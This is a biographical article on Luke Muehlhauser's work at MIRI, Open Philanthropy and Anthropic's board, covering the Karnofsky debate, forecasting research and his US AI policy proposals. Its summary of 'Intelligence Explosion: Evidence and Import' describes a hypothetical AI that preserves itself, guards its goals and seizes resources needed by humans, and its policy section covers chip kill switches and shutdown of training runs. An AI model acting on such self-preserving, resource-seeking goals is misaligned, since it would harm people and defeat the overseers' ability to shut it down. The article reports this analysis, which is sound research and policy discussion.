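# Luke Muehlhauser: his work at MIRI and Open Philanthropy and on Anthropic's board

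## Running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2011 to 2015

Luke Muehlhauser is an American researcher and grantmaker who works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. His field today is AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. His roles, in order:

- April 2011: intern at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
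- September 2011: research fellow there
- November 2011 to May 2015: executive director
- June 2015 to the present: Open Philanthropy, first as a researcher and later as head of its AI governance grantmaking
- Until May 2024: a seat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, held alongside his Open Philanthropy job

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first stated mission was to create a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky then came to doubt that greater intelligence would bring better morals, and the institute began working on how to make such a system safe.

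Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky was one of the most thorough critics of MIRI while Muehlhauser worked there.

### From intern to director

Before joining the institute, Muehlhauser had written a blog called Common Sense Atheism and then long posts for LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, but he had never managed anything. The institute ran an annual conference (the Singularity Summit), a visiting fellows programme and training in rationality. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011) about a plan for an expert panel to make sense of the literature on topics such as diet. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. GiveWell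 (2010) had already published Karnofsky's view that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, though he thought the risks it worried about were real.

When the board asked Muehlhauser to take over, he was reluctant to give up research. He described his approach in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's critique of May 2012. He read what experts said about a problem, consulted people who had solved it, and did what they said. Much of what he needed was in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. His fixes included a donor database and a strategic plan. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either.

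### Karnofsky's critique and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the rest were incorrect but the institute had not clearly answered them in writing. He continued to accept criticism of the institute's management while defending its arguments. He later named three texts as the official response: his own *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a long comment on recent reforms, and an essay by Yudkowsky.

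Karnofsky first objected to the institute's plan to develop a theory of "Friendly AI", a system whose utility function (the quantity it acts to maximise) fits human values. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if a team switched on such a system, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked a formal argument that it was safe. He reasoned that the proof, the formal definition of safety or the AI's model of the world could be wrong, and nobody would get a trial run. Muehlhauser accepted nearly all of this and added other ways the system could fail, such as its values shifting when it revised its concepts. But he thought the objection had force only if there was a safer alternative.

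Karnofsky distinguished a "tool", which calculates which action would maximise some parameter and reports the answer, from an "agent", which also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too, and people could use a powerful tool to test designs for an agent. The institute had published almost nothing on the distinction.

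Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had been silent on the subject, but he disputed Karnofsky's conclusion. Drawing on Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that a very capable tool has hidden dangers too, so the world needs the same safety specialists either way. As one commenter put it, people may follow a big, complicated plan without understanding what it does. Muehlhauser also argued that teams have an incentive to build agents because they are more powerful than tools, so if six teams hold back, a seventh can still build one. The leading models of 2026 do work as agents, alone or in large teams, which supports his point. But Karnofsky's preference for experiment has held up as well, since companies reached these systems by releasing weaker ones and correcting them, not through a single launch of a proven design.

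The remaining theoretical objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to general AI, which made it far more specific than it looked. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Muehlhauser answered that the case required no such jump, only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what people want, and that people could do some useful work beforehand. This argument was easier to defend but made the mission less specific, and Karnofsky replied that a broader mission sets a higher bar for the team pursuing it.

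Muehlhauser conceded most of the organisational criticisms. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and its endorsements thin, and that its staff, himself included, had often overrated their own rationality. On the theft, he said that the institute had consolidated its bank accounts and had three or four people checking them. He was also hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could eventually audit the books. Karnofsky had objected that staff were writing blog posts and running rationality training when their stated goal was AI theory. Muehlhauser replied that a research team needed a few million dollars a year and a supply of able mathematicians, and that building a movement was how to get both. He also resisted the suggestion that the institute should prove itself with commercial products, which he thought would mostly distract it.

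Karnofsky advised withholding money from the institute, perhaps by putting it in a fund reserved for later grants against existential risk. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the institute would be easier than starting another, and that reform required money. His reply did not persuade everyone, and one reader passed on a sceptic's summary of it, "yes we are bad but we will improve".

### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

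People who wanted Karnofsky to understand the institute's basic position had referred him to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon. Salamon later ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over the institute's rationality training. In the paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that if it arrives there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow, and that an uncontrolled transition could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

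On timing, Muehlhauser and Salamon note that AI forecasts have a poor record, and they decline to extrapolate from a single trend. They list what could slow progress (the end of Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries, social collapse, reluctance to build AI) and what could speed it up (better hardware and algorithms, very large datasets, neuroscience, commercial and military incentives). They end up with a wide range of possible dates.

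The argument that human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI relies on differences between software and brains. Software can run on more or faster hardware, and its owners can copy it in minutes, inspect it and edit it. Once an AI is as good at designing AI as its makers, it can improve its own design, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. This loop is called the "intelligence explosion".

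The danger comes from a system's goals. Whatever its final goal, a system will usually be more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal intact and acquires resources. Human values are complicated, so a carelessly specified goal will leave out things people care about, and a powerful optimiser pursuing it would use up what people need to live. Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that safety research should outpace capability research. They consider limited designs, such as a machine that only answers questions, but warn that these have dangers too.

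Karnofsky objected that the paper takes for granted that an advanced AI will have goals and act on them. A commenter on his post had nearly the opposite complaint about the institute's papers. The commenter thought it was obvious that human-level AI was likely before 2100 and saw no need for the papers to argue for it.

The commenter's attitude has aged well. Computing power and huge datasets did drive progress, as Muehlhauser and Salamon said they might, and "before 2100" now looks cautious. The feedback loop they described has partly appeared. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) described companies using AI to speed up AI research, and argued that full automation could produce gains large enough to overcome diminishing returns. It also noted that AI systems struggled with longer tasks. By late 2026 they often finish software work that would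 take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. People still direct the research, though, so the runaway version of the loop remains a forecast. The picture of a programmer writing down a goal has dated most. Developers now train neural networks on vast amounts of text and feedback, which makes it hard to know what goals, if any, a system has picked up.

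### From outreach to mathematics

Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky that movement-building had to come first, but less than a year later he had moved on from it. Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced in December 2012 that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. CFAR became independent, and in January 2013 the institute took its present name.

MIRI (2013) explained the rest in an April post, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. Research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing public outreach with prestige that MIRI could not match. Strategy research was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it well, and academics tended to ignore it as speculative. A clearly stated mathematical problem, however, could interest mathematicians who did not care about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

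That result came from a workshop of four people in November 2012. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The participants found a partial way round this by letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. MIRI cared because a self-improving AI would have to reason about systems like itself. A related problem is the "Löbian obstacle": an AI that acts only on formal proof cannot in general prove that its own proof system is trustworthy. It therefore struggles to justify building a successor that uses the same system. Further workshops would cost about $5,000 each, so MIRI could test the approach before hiring anyone.

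Muehlhauser's annual reviews of MIRI were unusually frank. The operations part of *2013 in Review* (2013) describes a larger office near the Berkeley campus, an exemption from the annual cap on skilled-worker visas, and software for tracking time, donations and payroll. Muehlhauser wrote that these improvements had taken too much of his own time, and that he should have delegated the logistics of some workshops instead of running them himself. More than 450 people had signed up on a volunteer site, but together they did only about 25 hours of work a month. He had also made little progress on ways to measure success, a problem similar to Karnofsky's complaint about feedback 19 months earlier.

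The research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimated that MIRI had done about as much public work on Friendly AI that year as in all previous years combined. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counted 14 technical papers and reports for 2014, against 10 in 2013, seven of them very short. The number of full-time technical researchers grew from one at the start of 2014 to four by March 2015, but Muehlhauser judged that the research programme had grown less than he wanted, mostly because he lacked staff to do the recruiting. MIRI did less strategy work than before, though it published 54 interviews with experts in 2014 and also commissioned historical studies.

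MIRI's funding was less steady. Its *2013 in Review* (2014) listed about $1.66 million in donations for the twelve months from March 2013, including $89,000 in kind, and estimated growth of about 75% over 2012. Nearly a third of the donations came from one gift of cryptocurrency by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Earlier years are a poor comparison because MIRI had since sold the Summit and CFAR had left. In 2014, MIRI received $1,237,557 in contributions. It had hoped for $1.7 million but chose to prioritize recruitment over fundraising.

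### Did he turn the institute around?

The claim that Muehlhauser turned the institute around comes largely from people close to it. Timelines repeats the claim, crediting him with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation among donors. In May 2012, when he had been director for six months, a commenter on Karnofsky's post was already calling him "the one turning things around." Karnofsky, who had no reason to flatter him, called the new leadership "a step forward" but declined to judge the institute on such a short record.

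The claim is convincing on management, because the changes were concrete and Yudkowsky's own account of the earlier years supports it. But Muehlhauser shared the credit, writing that things had been improving before he arrived and that Amy Willey Labenz, whom the institute hired in December 2009, was largely responsible for the tighter financial controls. Yudkowsky's writing also helped bring in many of the larger donors. Of the roughly 35 who answered MIRI's survey for 2013, 25 had first come across the institute through his blog posts or his Harry Potter fan fiction.

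It is harder to say whether MIRI was right to turn to mathematics. The change gave it a clear identity and a research staff. But MIRI (2024) reported that it had begun scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and now concentrates on work aimed at policymakers and the public, which is the kind Muehlhauser had cut.

### The handover to Nate Soares

Muehlhauser announced his departure in MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*. He gave his "passion for doing research" as the reason. GiveWell had offered him a research position starting on 1 June 2015. The job was with the Open Philanthropy Project, then still part of GiveWell, whose co-founder had advised donors not to give to MIRI.

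Nate Soares, who had joined MIRI as a researcher in April 2014, succeeded Muehlhauser with the unanimous support of the board. Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected the biggest change to be more engagement with mainstream academia. He thought Muehlhauser would probably have done the same once the research team had grown.

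## Research on history, forecasting and moral status

At MIRI, Muehlhauser began checking claims about the future of AI against history, and he continued doing so in the research job he took in 2015.

### The case studies at MIRI

One such claim was that governments would handle AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) sensibly. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick studied how policymakers had handled earlier problems. He and MIRI listed six features that would make a past case resemble AGI, including unpredictable timing, a need for global coordination and a strong personal incentive for policymakers to get it right. Climate change was a poor match on incentives because most of the harm falls on poor people in poor countries. The 2008 financial crisis was a better match. It hurt many powerful people, yet they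 failed to see it coming or to act together, and Sinick took this as a small but significant reason to doubt that they would manage AI well. His view of the crisis came from one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI presented the findings as preliminary.

Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, then studied two cases in more depth. Her interview with Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, dates from April 2014, when Muehlhauser was still director. Her reports on the two cases came out in 2015, after he had left.

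Grace chose what to look for by asking Alexander Berger, a sceptic then at GiveWell, what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. He said that the problem is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, and the prediction behind it is complicated. He also said that the remedies may be useless if the danger is not real, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and the work starts 15 years or more in advance. If past efforts with these features had succeeded, there would be less reason for pessimism.

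The physicist Leó Szilárd nearly fit this description. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts that he patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Szilárd later persuaded physicists and journal editors to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. That effort largely failed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. The paper prompted several countries to start weapons programmes.

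According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, Szilárd probably slowed the German project a little, but it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. After he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee, but the committee does not seem to be why the American programme later sped up. Szilárd may therefore have changed little, even though he foresaw the technology 11 years ahead. MIRI warned that nobody had independently vetted these conclusions.

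The other case was the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where biologists wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that scientists everywhere had respected a voluntary pause on some experiments before the meeting. The US National Institutes of Health then made the rules a condition of funding. The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, though laboratories became safer in general.

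Asilomar has a serious weakness as a parallel to AI. The scientists were responding to experiments they could already do, and one organiser, David Baltimore, recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Many of the field's leaders also backed the effort from the start. The conference helped biologists avoid outside regulation, and Grace left open whether that was good for anyone else. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) considers this model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule, to be the meeting's real legacy.

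Two cases are too few to show how often early action works. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to found, later looked for more. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher spent about half an hour on each of some 20 cases and scored their resemblance to AI safety work out of 10. None scored higher than Szilárd's 7.24. Antibiotic resistance came closest at 7.11, because Alexander Fleming had warned of it in 1945, and Asilomar scored 5.7. The scores were so uncertain that more than half of the cases could plausibly have ranked above Szilárd's.

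In most of these cases people had more feedback than the researcher expected. The same may be true of those working on AI, or AI may be unusual; the survey doesn't show which. In a report on the atomic bomb, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) compared its development to another traveller's journey "in a nearby land". He suggested that such a history can alert people to dangers but can't serve as a map.

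### How young fields grow

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written at Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) asked how philanthropists had helped small fields of research or advocacy to grow. He drew candidates from collections of philanthropic case studies, colleagues' suggestions and his own reading. He favoured fields that resembled AI safety research as it stood in mid-2016 and that had usable histories. Bioethics was the only field he studied fairly thoroughly.

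Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment then raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, with money from donors. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

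Bioethicists were ready when courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, and they also had the textbooks. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser thought that philanthropists had probably played a major part in this by spending $10 million to $20 million. He added that they had mostly done obvious things and been lucky that these had so much effect, and that his account "might be substantially wrong".

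Muehlhauser took a comparison with Europe from a history by Robert Baker. Europe had the same medical inventions, but its medical societies kept control of ethics, and bioethicists never gained as much influence as they did in the United States. This suggests the gap American doctors left in ethics mattered at least as much as the grants.

Cryonicists freeze people whom medicine can no longer save, hoping that future doctors will revive them. The field did badly, preserving only around 250 people in about 50 years. Its advocates sought popular attention before they had done much science, and they were dismissive of cryobiologists, the scientists best placed to help them. Cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser found similar hostility between chemists and advocates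 of molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines.

He was very unsure whether any of this had held the fields back. Much of the story about cryobiologists comes from a cryonicist, and both fields may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful. Still, the pattern would have been familiar to him, because MIRI had run a popular conference for years before it produced much technical work.

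Muehlhauser mainly concluded that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and research centres, often work. His evidence is too weak to show that they work often, because one of his starting points was a casebook of foundations' greatest successes and he had no comparison group of fields that received similar grants but failed to develop. He did note that a successful strategy may work less well for a movement without rich natural allies. Neoliberal economists patiently cultivated academics and think tanks from the 1940s, but their ideas also suited big business, which helped to pay for spreading them.

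### What past AI forecasts show

Open Philanthropy also wanted to form a view on when human-level AI might arrive. A common objection to such forecasts was that the field had always promised too much. Muehlhauser read histories of AI and traced well-known predictions to their original sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016).

Muehlhauser found one peak of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that it would come in 1978. Other famous examples looked weaker in context. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and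 the journalist made enough mistakes, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make the denial believable.

The field was more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% put human-level AI more than 50 years away. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues what would follow if they oversold their work again.

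Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and Muehlhauser noted that people from other social circles might have found quite different forecasts. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

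Muehlhauser then asked whether he would have believed the early hype himself. To test this, he read a 1965 critique of AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He had expected little from a scholar of Heidegger, but he judged the critique largely correct "for roughly the right reasons". He guessed that with under 15 hours of study he might well have believed the optimists, and that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with more cautious figures such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Nobody can check this guess, and he acknowledged that he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next 50 years had gone. But his reading of the original sources does weaken the objection he started with, because one clear episode of overconfidence about human-level AI is weak grounds for dismissing every later forecast.

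### Scoring long-range forecasts

Whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead is a broader question. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies that had scored large sets of old forecasts, and commissioned a new one from a team whose earlier methods were unusually transparent. He learned little from any of them, for seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague. One from 1964 promised "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining the word.
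2. The facts needed to check a forecast may be missing. A 1967 forecast counted Americans aged 14 and over, but one of the two available sources started at 15 and the two disagreed.
3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%.
4. There is usually no simple method to compare against, so a forecaster who picked easy questions can look skilled.
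5. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, since often nobody planned to check the answers.
6. Very few studies could show why some forecasts did better than others, for instance by assigning methods at random.
7. The forecasts may be unlike the ones a grantmaker needs.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. He asked experts precise questions about politics and economics, some about events 25 years ahead. When he published in 2005, the outcomes of only a few ten-year forecasts were known. People sometimes cite his work as evidence that expert accuracy falls towards chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that the drop was smaller than he had assumed.

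Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy staff wrote most of their forecasts quickly while filling in a form about a grant, often too vaguely for anyone to score later. They would keep making forecasts anyway, in the hope of learning something in the long run.

This negative finding is only that good evidence is missing, so it is better supported than the lessons from the case studies. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to judge. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023) could already use the answers to 69 of them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. But the questions covered periods of six months to a little over six years, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for decades ahead.

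### The industrial revolution

Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In an essay on his own website, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Muehlhauser tried to show how demanding this definition is. He used six measures: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in democracies. On his charts, the lines barely move for many centuries and then turn sharply after about 1800. Major historical events such as the fall of Rome hardly show on them.

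The turn is so large that moderate errors in the data would not remove it. But the older figures are rough reconstructions, and industry was bound to change energy use and military power. Other measures, such as family life or religious belief, might make earlier centuries look less static. The essay also gives no reason to think that AI will have an effect of that size.

### Consciousness and moral status

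Open Philanthropy also funds work on animal welfare, so it needed a view on which creatures are "moral patients", beings that matter morally for their own sake. In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser took consciousness as his main test and compared what scientists knew about the brains and behaviour of different animals. No theory of consciousness convinced him, and he found no single feature that reliably marks a conscious animal. He still estimated the probability that particular species are conscious in a way he would care about, at roughly 80% for chickens, 70% for rainbow trout and 10% for fruit flies. He reached these numbers by judgement, not by a formula, and someone else could reach quite different ones from the same evidence.

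### Reasoning Transparency

Muehlhauser set out his rules for writing up this kind of work in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017). He advises writers to open with a summary that links to the details and to make clear which considerations matter most to the conclusion. They should also say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it, such as a careful review, a quick skim or a half-remembered conversation.

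His report on long-range forecasting follows the rules closely. It opens with the disappointing result and the seven reasons, each linked to its own section. In a footnote, he admits that he had not vetted the studies of how people interpret words such as "likely". He was already making such admissions before he wrote the rules. In the 2016 report on AI forecasts, he said that he gave up on an early critique of AI by the librarian Mortimer Taube after four unpersuasive chapters.

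This helps a funder because a colleague deciding on a grant can see which claims to rely on. But it doesn't make up for a small sample or reveal cases that Muehlhauser never came across. Readers also have to take many of his "impressions" on trust, since he wrote that he could not easily summarise all the evidence behind them. He said he would be curious whether people who read similar sources came away with the same impressions.

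## Funding AI governance and proposing US policy

By 2020 Muehlhauser had moved from research to grantmaking and led Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance. He explained what he wanted to fund, and why he found it hard to choose, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020).

He began with an example of other donors' success. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of the danger by Ash Carter and colleagues, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the senators' bill. By 2013 the programme it created had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

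People who work on AI governance often describe a similar sequence of steps. Strategy research identifies broad goals worth pursuing, and "tactics" research looks for plans to achieve them. Policy specialists turn a plan into a precise request, advocates take it to people with power, and officials carry it out. In 1991 the goal was obvious, since hardly anyone in Washington wanted unsecured warheads. Muehlhauser thought AI governance was stuck at the first step, identifying which goals to pursue.

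### Few goals were clearly good

Muehlhauser was looking for "intermediate goals", nearer aims such as a particular law that would improve the long-run outcome of AI. He didn't know whether achieving the goals he considered would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might leave too little time to make AI safe, though it might also bring growth and calmer politics.

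He used an example to show why this matters to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. A second $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of success, but a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000. Open Philanthropy was willing to make many bets that failed, but it found bets that could cause harm much less attractive.

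Muehlhauser therefore favoured four kinds of grant:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals he already trusted, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are reliable
- scholarships, career advice and other ways to build the field, which his earlier case studies had suggested often work
- training and advice for governments and companies

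Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance. He roughly estimated that 22 were almost entirely for it. Recipients included Washington think tanks, university researchers and, in 2017, OpenAI.

Building a field leaves some uncertainty about whether the funding will do good or harm, because the people a funder trains may later push for harmful policies or help companies build AI faster. But it postpones the choice of policy until more is known.

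In 2021 Muehlhauser explained why he still struggled to spend money well. Very few people shared his focus on the very long-run effects of AI. He could have funded others to pursue useful goals, but he didn't know which goals were useful. It was also hard to define research projects that would answer that question when the researchers didn't share his focus. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with experienced people in the field, and they disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would make catastrophe less likely.

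One reader who worked on government policy found this hard to believe. The reader thought it was fairly easy to find sound goals, such as preparing officials to make good decisions about AI when it matters, and saw little published work that tried to find them. Muehlhauser replied that much of the work was private and had usually failed to persuade people who didn't already agree with it. Some people doubted even the goal of making governments smarter about AI, including some who thought it harmless but unimportant. The reader had a point about publishing more of the work, because outsiders can't easily judge it while it is private.

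Muehlhauser advised individuals to build skills and credibility for a future "crunch time", a few years when decisions might matter most. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would probably start between 2025 and 2060. He also pointed people to Open Philanthropy's new technology policy fellowship, an early version of the placements that critics later attacked.

In late 2022, other researchers contacted 229 people for the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* and asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. They received 107 responses.

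### The Georgetown grant

Muehlhauser's largest early grant funded advice to government. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Muehlhauser was the grant's investigator, responsible for examining the case for it.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why the funder supported the center (CSET). Governments would face more and more decisions about AI, and nobody could foresee the details, so it made sense to pay for good advice in general. The funder also thought national security officials cared too much about staying ahead in technology. A lead over rivals doesn't prevent accidents, and racing to keep it can make them more likely. CSET would study AI and security, brief officials and train people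 for policy jobs.

Much of the case for funding CSET rested on its first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also worried that CSET might be premature, or might do harm by attracting government regulation of AI too early.

Matheny did leave, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) dates his first White House job to March 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET. Together with an $8 million grant from January, this brought its total support to almost $102 million.

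The grant clearly met one of its aims, preparing people for government. Matheny brought Ben Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team, into the White House, where Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. It is harder to say whether this made AI safer, and Muehlhauser saw both advantages and drawbacks in the chip controls. CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain were also among the research he found most useful.

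The latest totals don't show how much went to AI governance, because they cover the whole organisation or other teams. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Its technical AI safety grants, which a different team makes, grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the organisation's giving since 2011 at about $7 billion and expected $2 billion in 2026.

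### Twelve ideas for US policy

By April 2023, Muehlhauser was ready to name some goals. He wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) that the United States generally regulates too much. But he thought ambitious AI rules were justified because half of the AI experts who answered one survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Three of his ideas concern the chips that companies need to train AI:

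- Track advanced chips, and require a licence to gather large numbers of them in one place. A company can't train a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability) at a reasonable cost without such a cluster, so the government would know where training could happen.
- Require security features on the chips themselves. Officials could use these to check that owners obey export rules, to limit how many chips work together or to switch them off remotely. Firmware updates could add them to existing chips, but features in the silicon would be harder to tamper with.
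- Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly, such as a power switch with no network connection. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centres had no such switch. Remote shutdown could also help, but a cyberattack might disable it.

Four more apply to frontier models:

- Require a licence to develop one, so that the government knows who is building what and can limit how far dangerous models spread.
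- Control their export to anyone abroad. The threshold could be the amount of computing used in training, for example as much as $1 billion could buy in 2023. The rule would also restrict some online access, because a rival could use a model's answers to train a smaller one that performs almost as well.
- Set strict security standards, covering buildings and staff as well as computers, to stop others from obtaining the models during or after training.
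- Require demanding safety tests, including some by an independent auditor.

These ideas depend on each other. Muehlhauser noted that a developer with undeclared chips could escape the other controls, and that security rules are hard to enforce if nobody knows who is training frontier models. A government that adopted only one or two of them might therefore gain much less than it expected.

He suggested a narrow exemption from antitrust law for developers, because competing companies may fear that working together on safety is illegal. He also wanted developers to report certain accidents and near misses, as airlines do, to a regulator that would keep many of the reports confidential. He wanted the law to make clear when developers are liable for physical or financial harm, including harm from poor security or from models that take actions on their own. The prospect of paying damages would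 give developers a reason to spend more on safety.

The last two ideas were for public research funding. One would fund work on alignment (getting AI to do what its designers intend), interpretability (finding out how models produce their answers) and ways to test models. Muehlhauser warned that loosely defined grants of this kind could speed up AI more than they improved safety. The other would fund defensive computer security, where he thought even broad funding would help.

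He presented the list as his own views, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, whose board he sat on. He said that none of the ideas was original to him, that none had received enough scrutiny or was detailed enough to put into law, and that any of them could do more harm than good. He didn't expect the post to convince anyone, since it left out most of his reasoning.

A year earlier, Muehlhauser had weakly supported subsidies for US chip factories and AI research, but he now leaned against them because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. He opposed a national computing service for researchers for a similar reason. He had not yet prioritised laws whose only benefit was to slow AI down, such as stricter copyright rules for training data. He cared more about governments being able to slow AI in the most dangerous period, which he thought still lay ahead.

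### What governments adopted

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that resembled parts of the list. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. It did not require licences, however. A paper from the think tank RAND warned that a new president could overturn the order, as a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) noted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

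The export idea had a similar fate. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced closed models as well as chips, and the Trump administration rescinded it. Both measures were executive actions, which a president can reverse without Congress.

State law has lasted longer. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report critical safety incidents to the state. The reporting requirement resembles Muehlhauser's idea, but the law doesn't require a licence or an outside audit.

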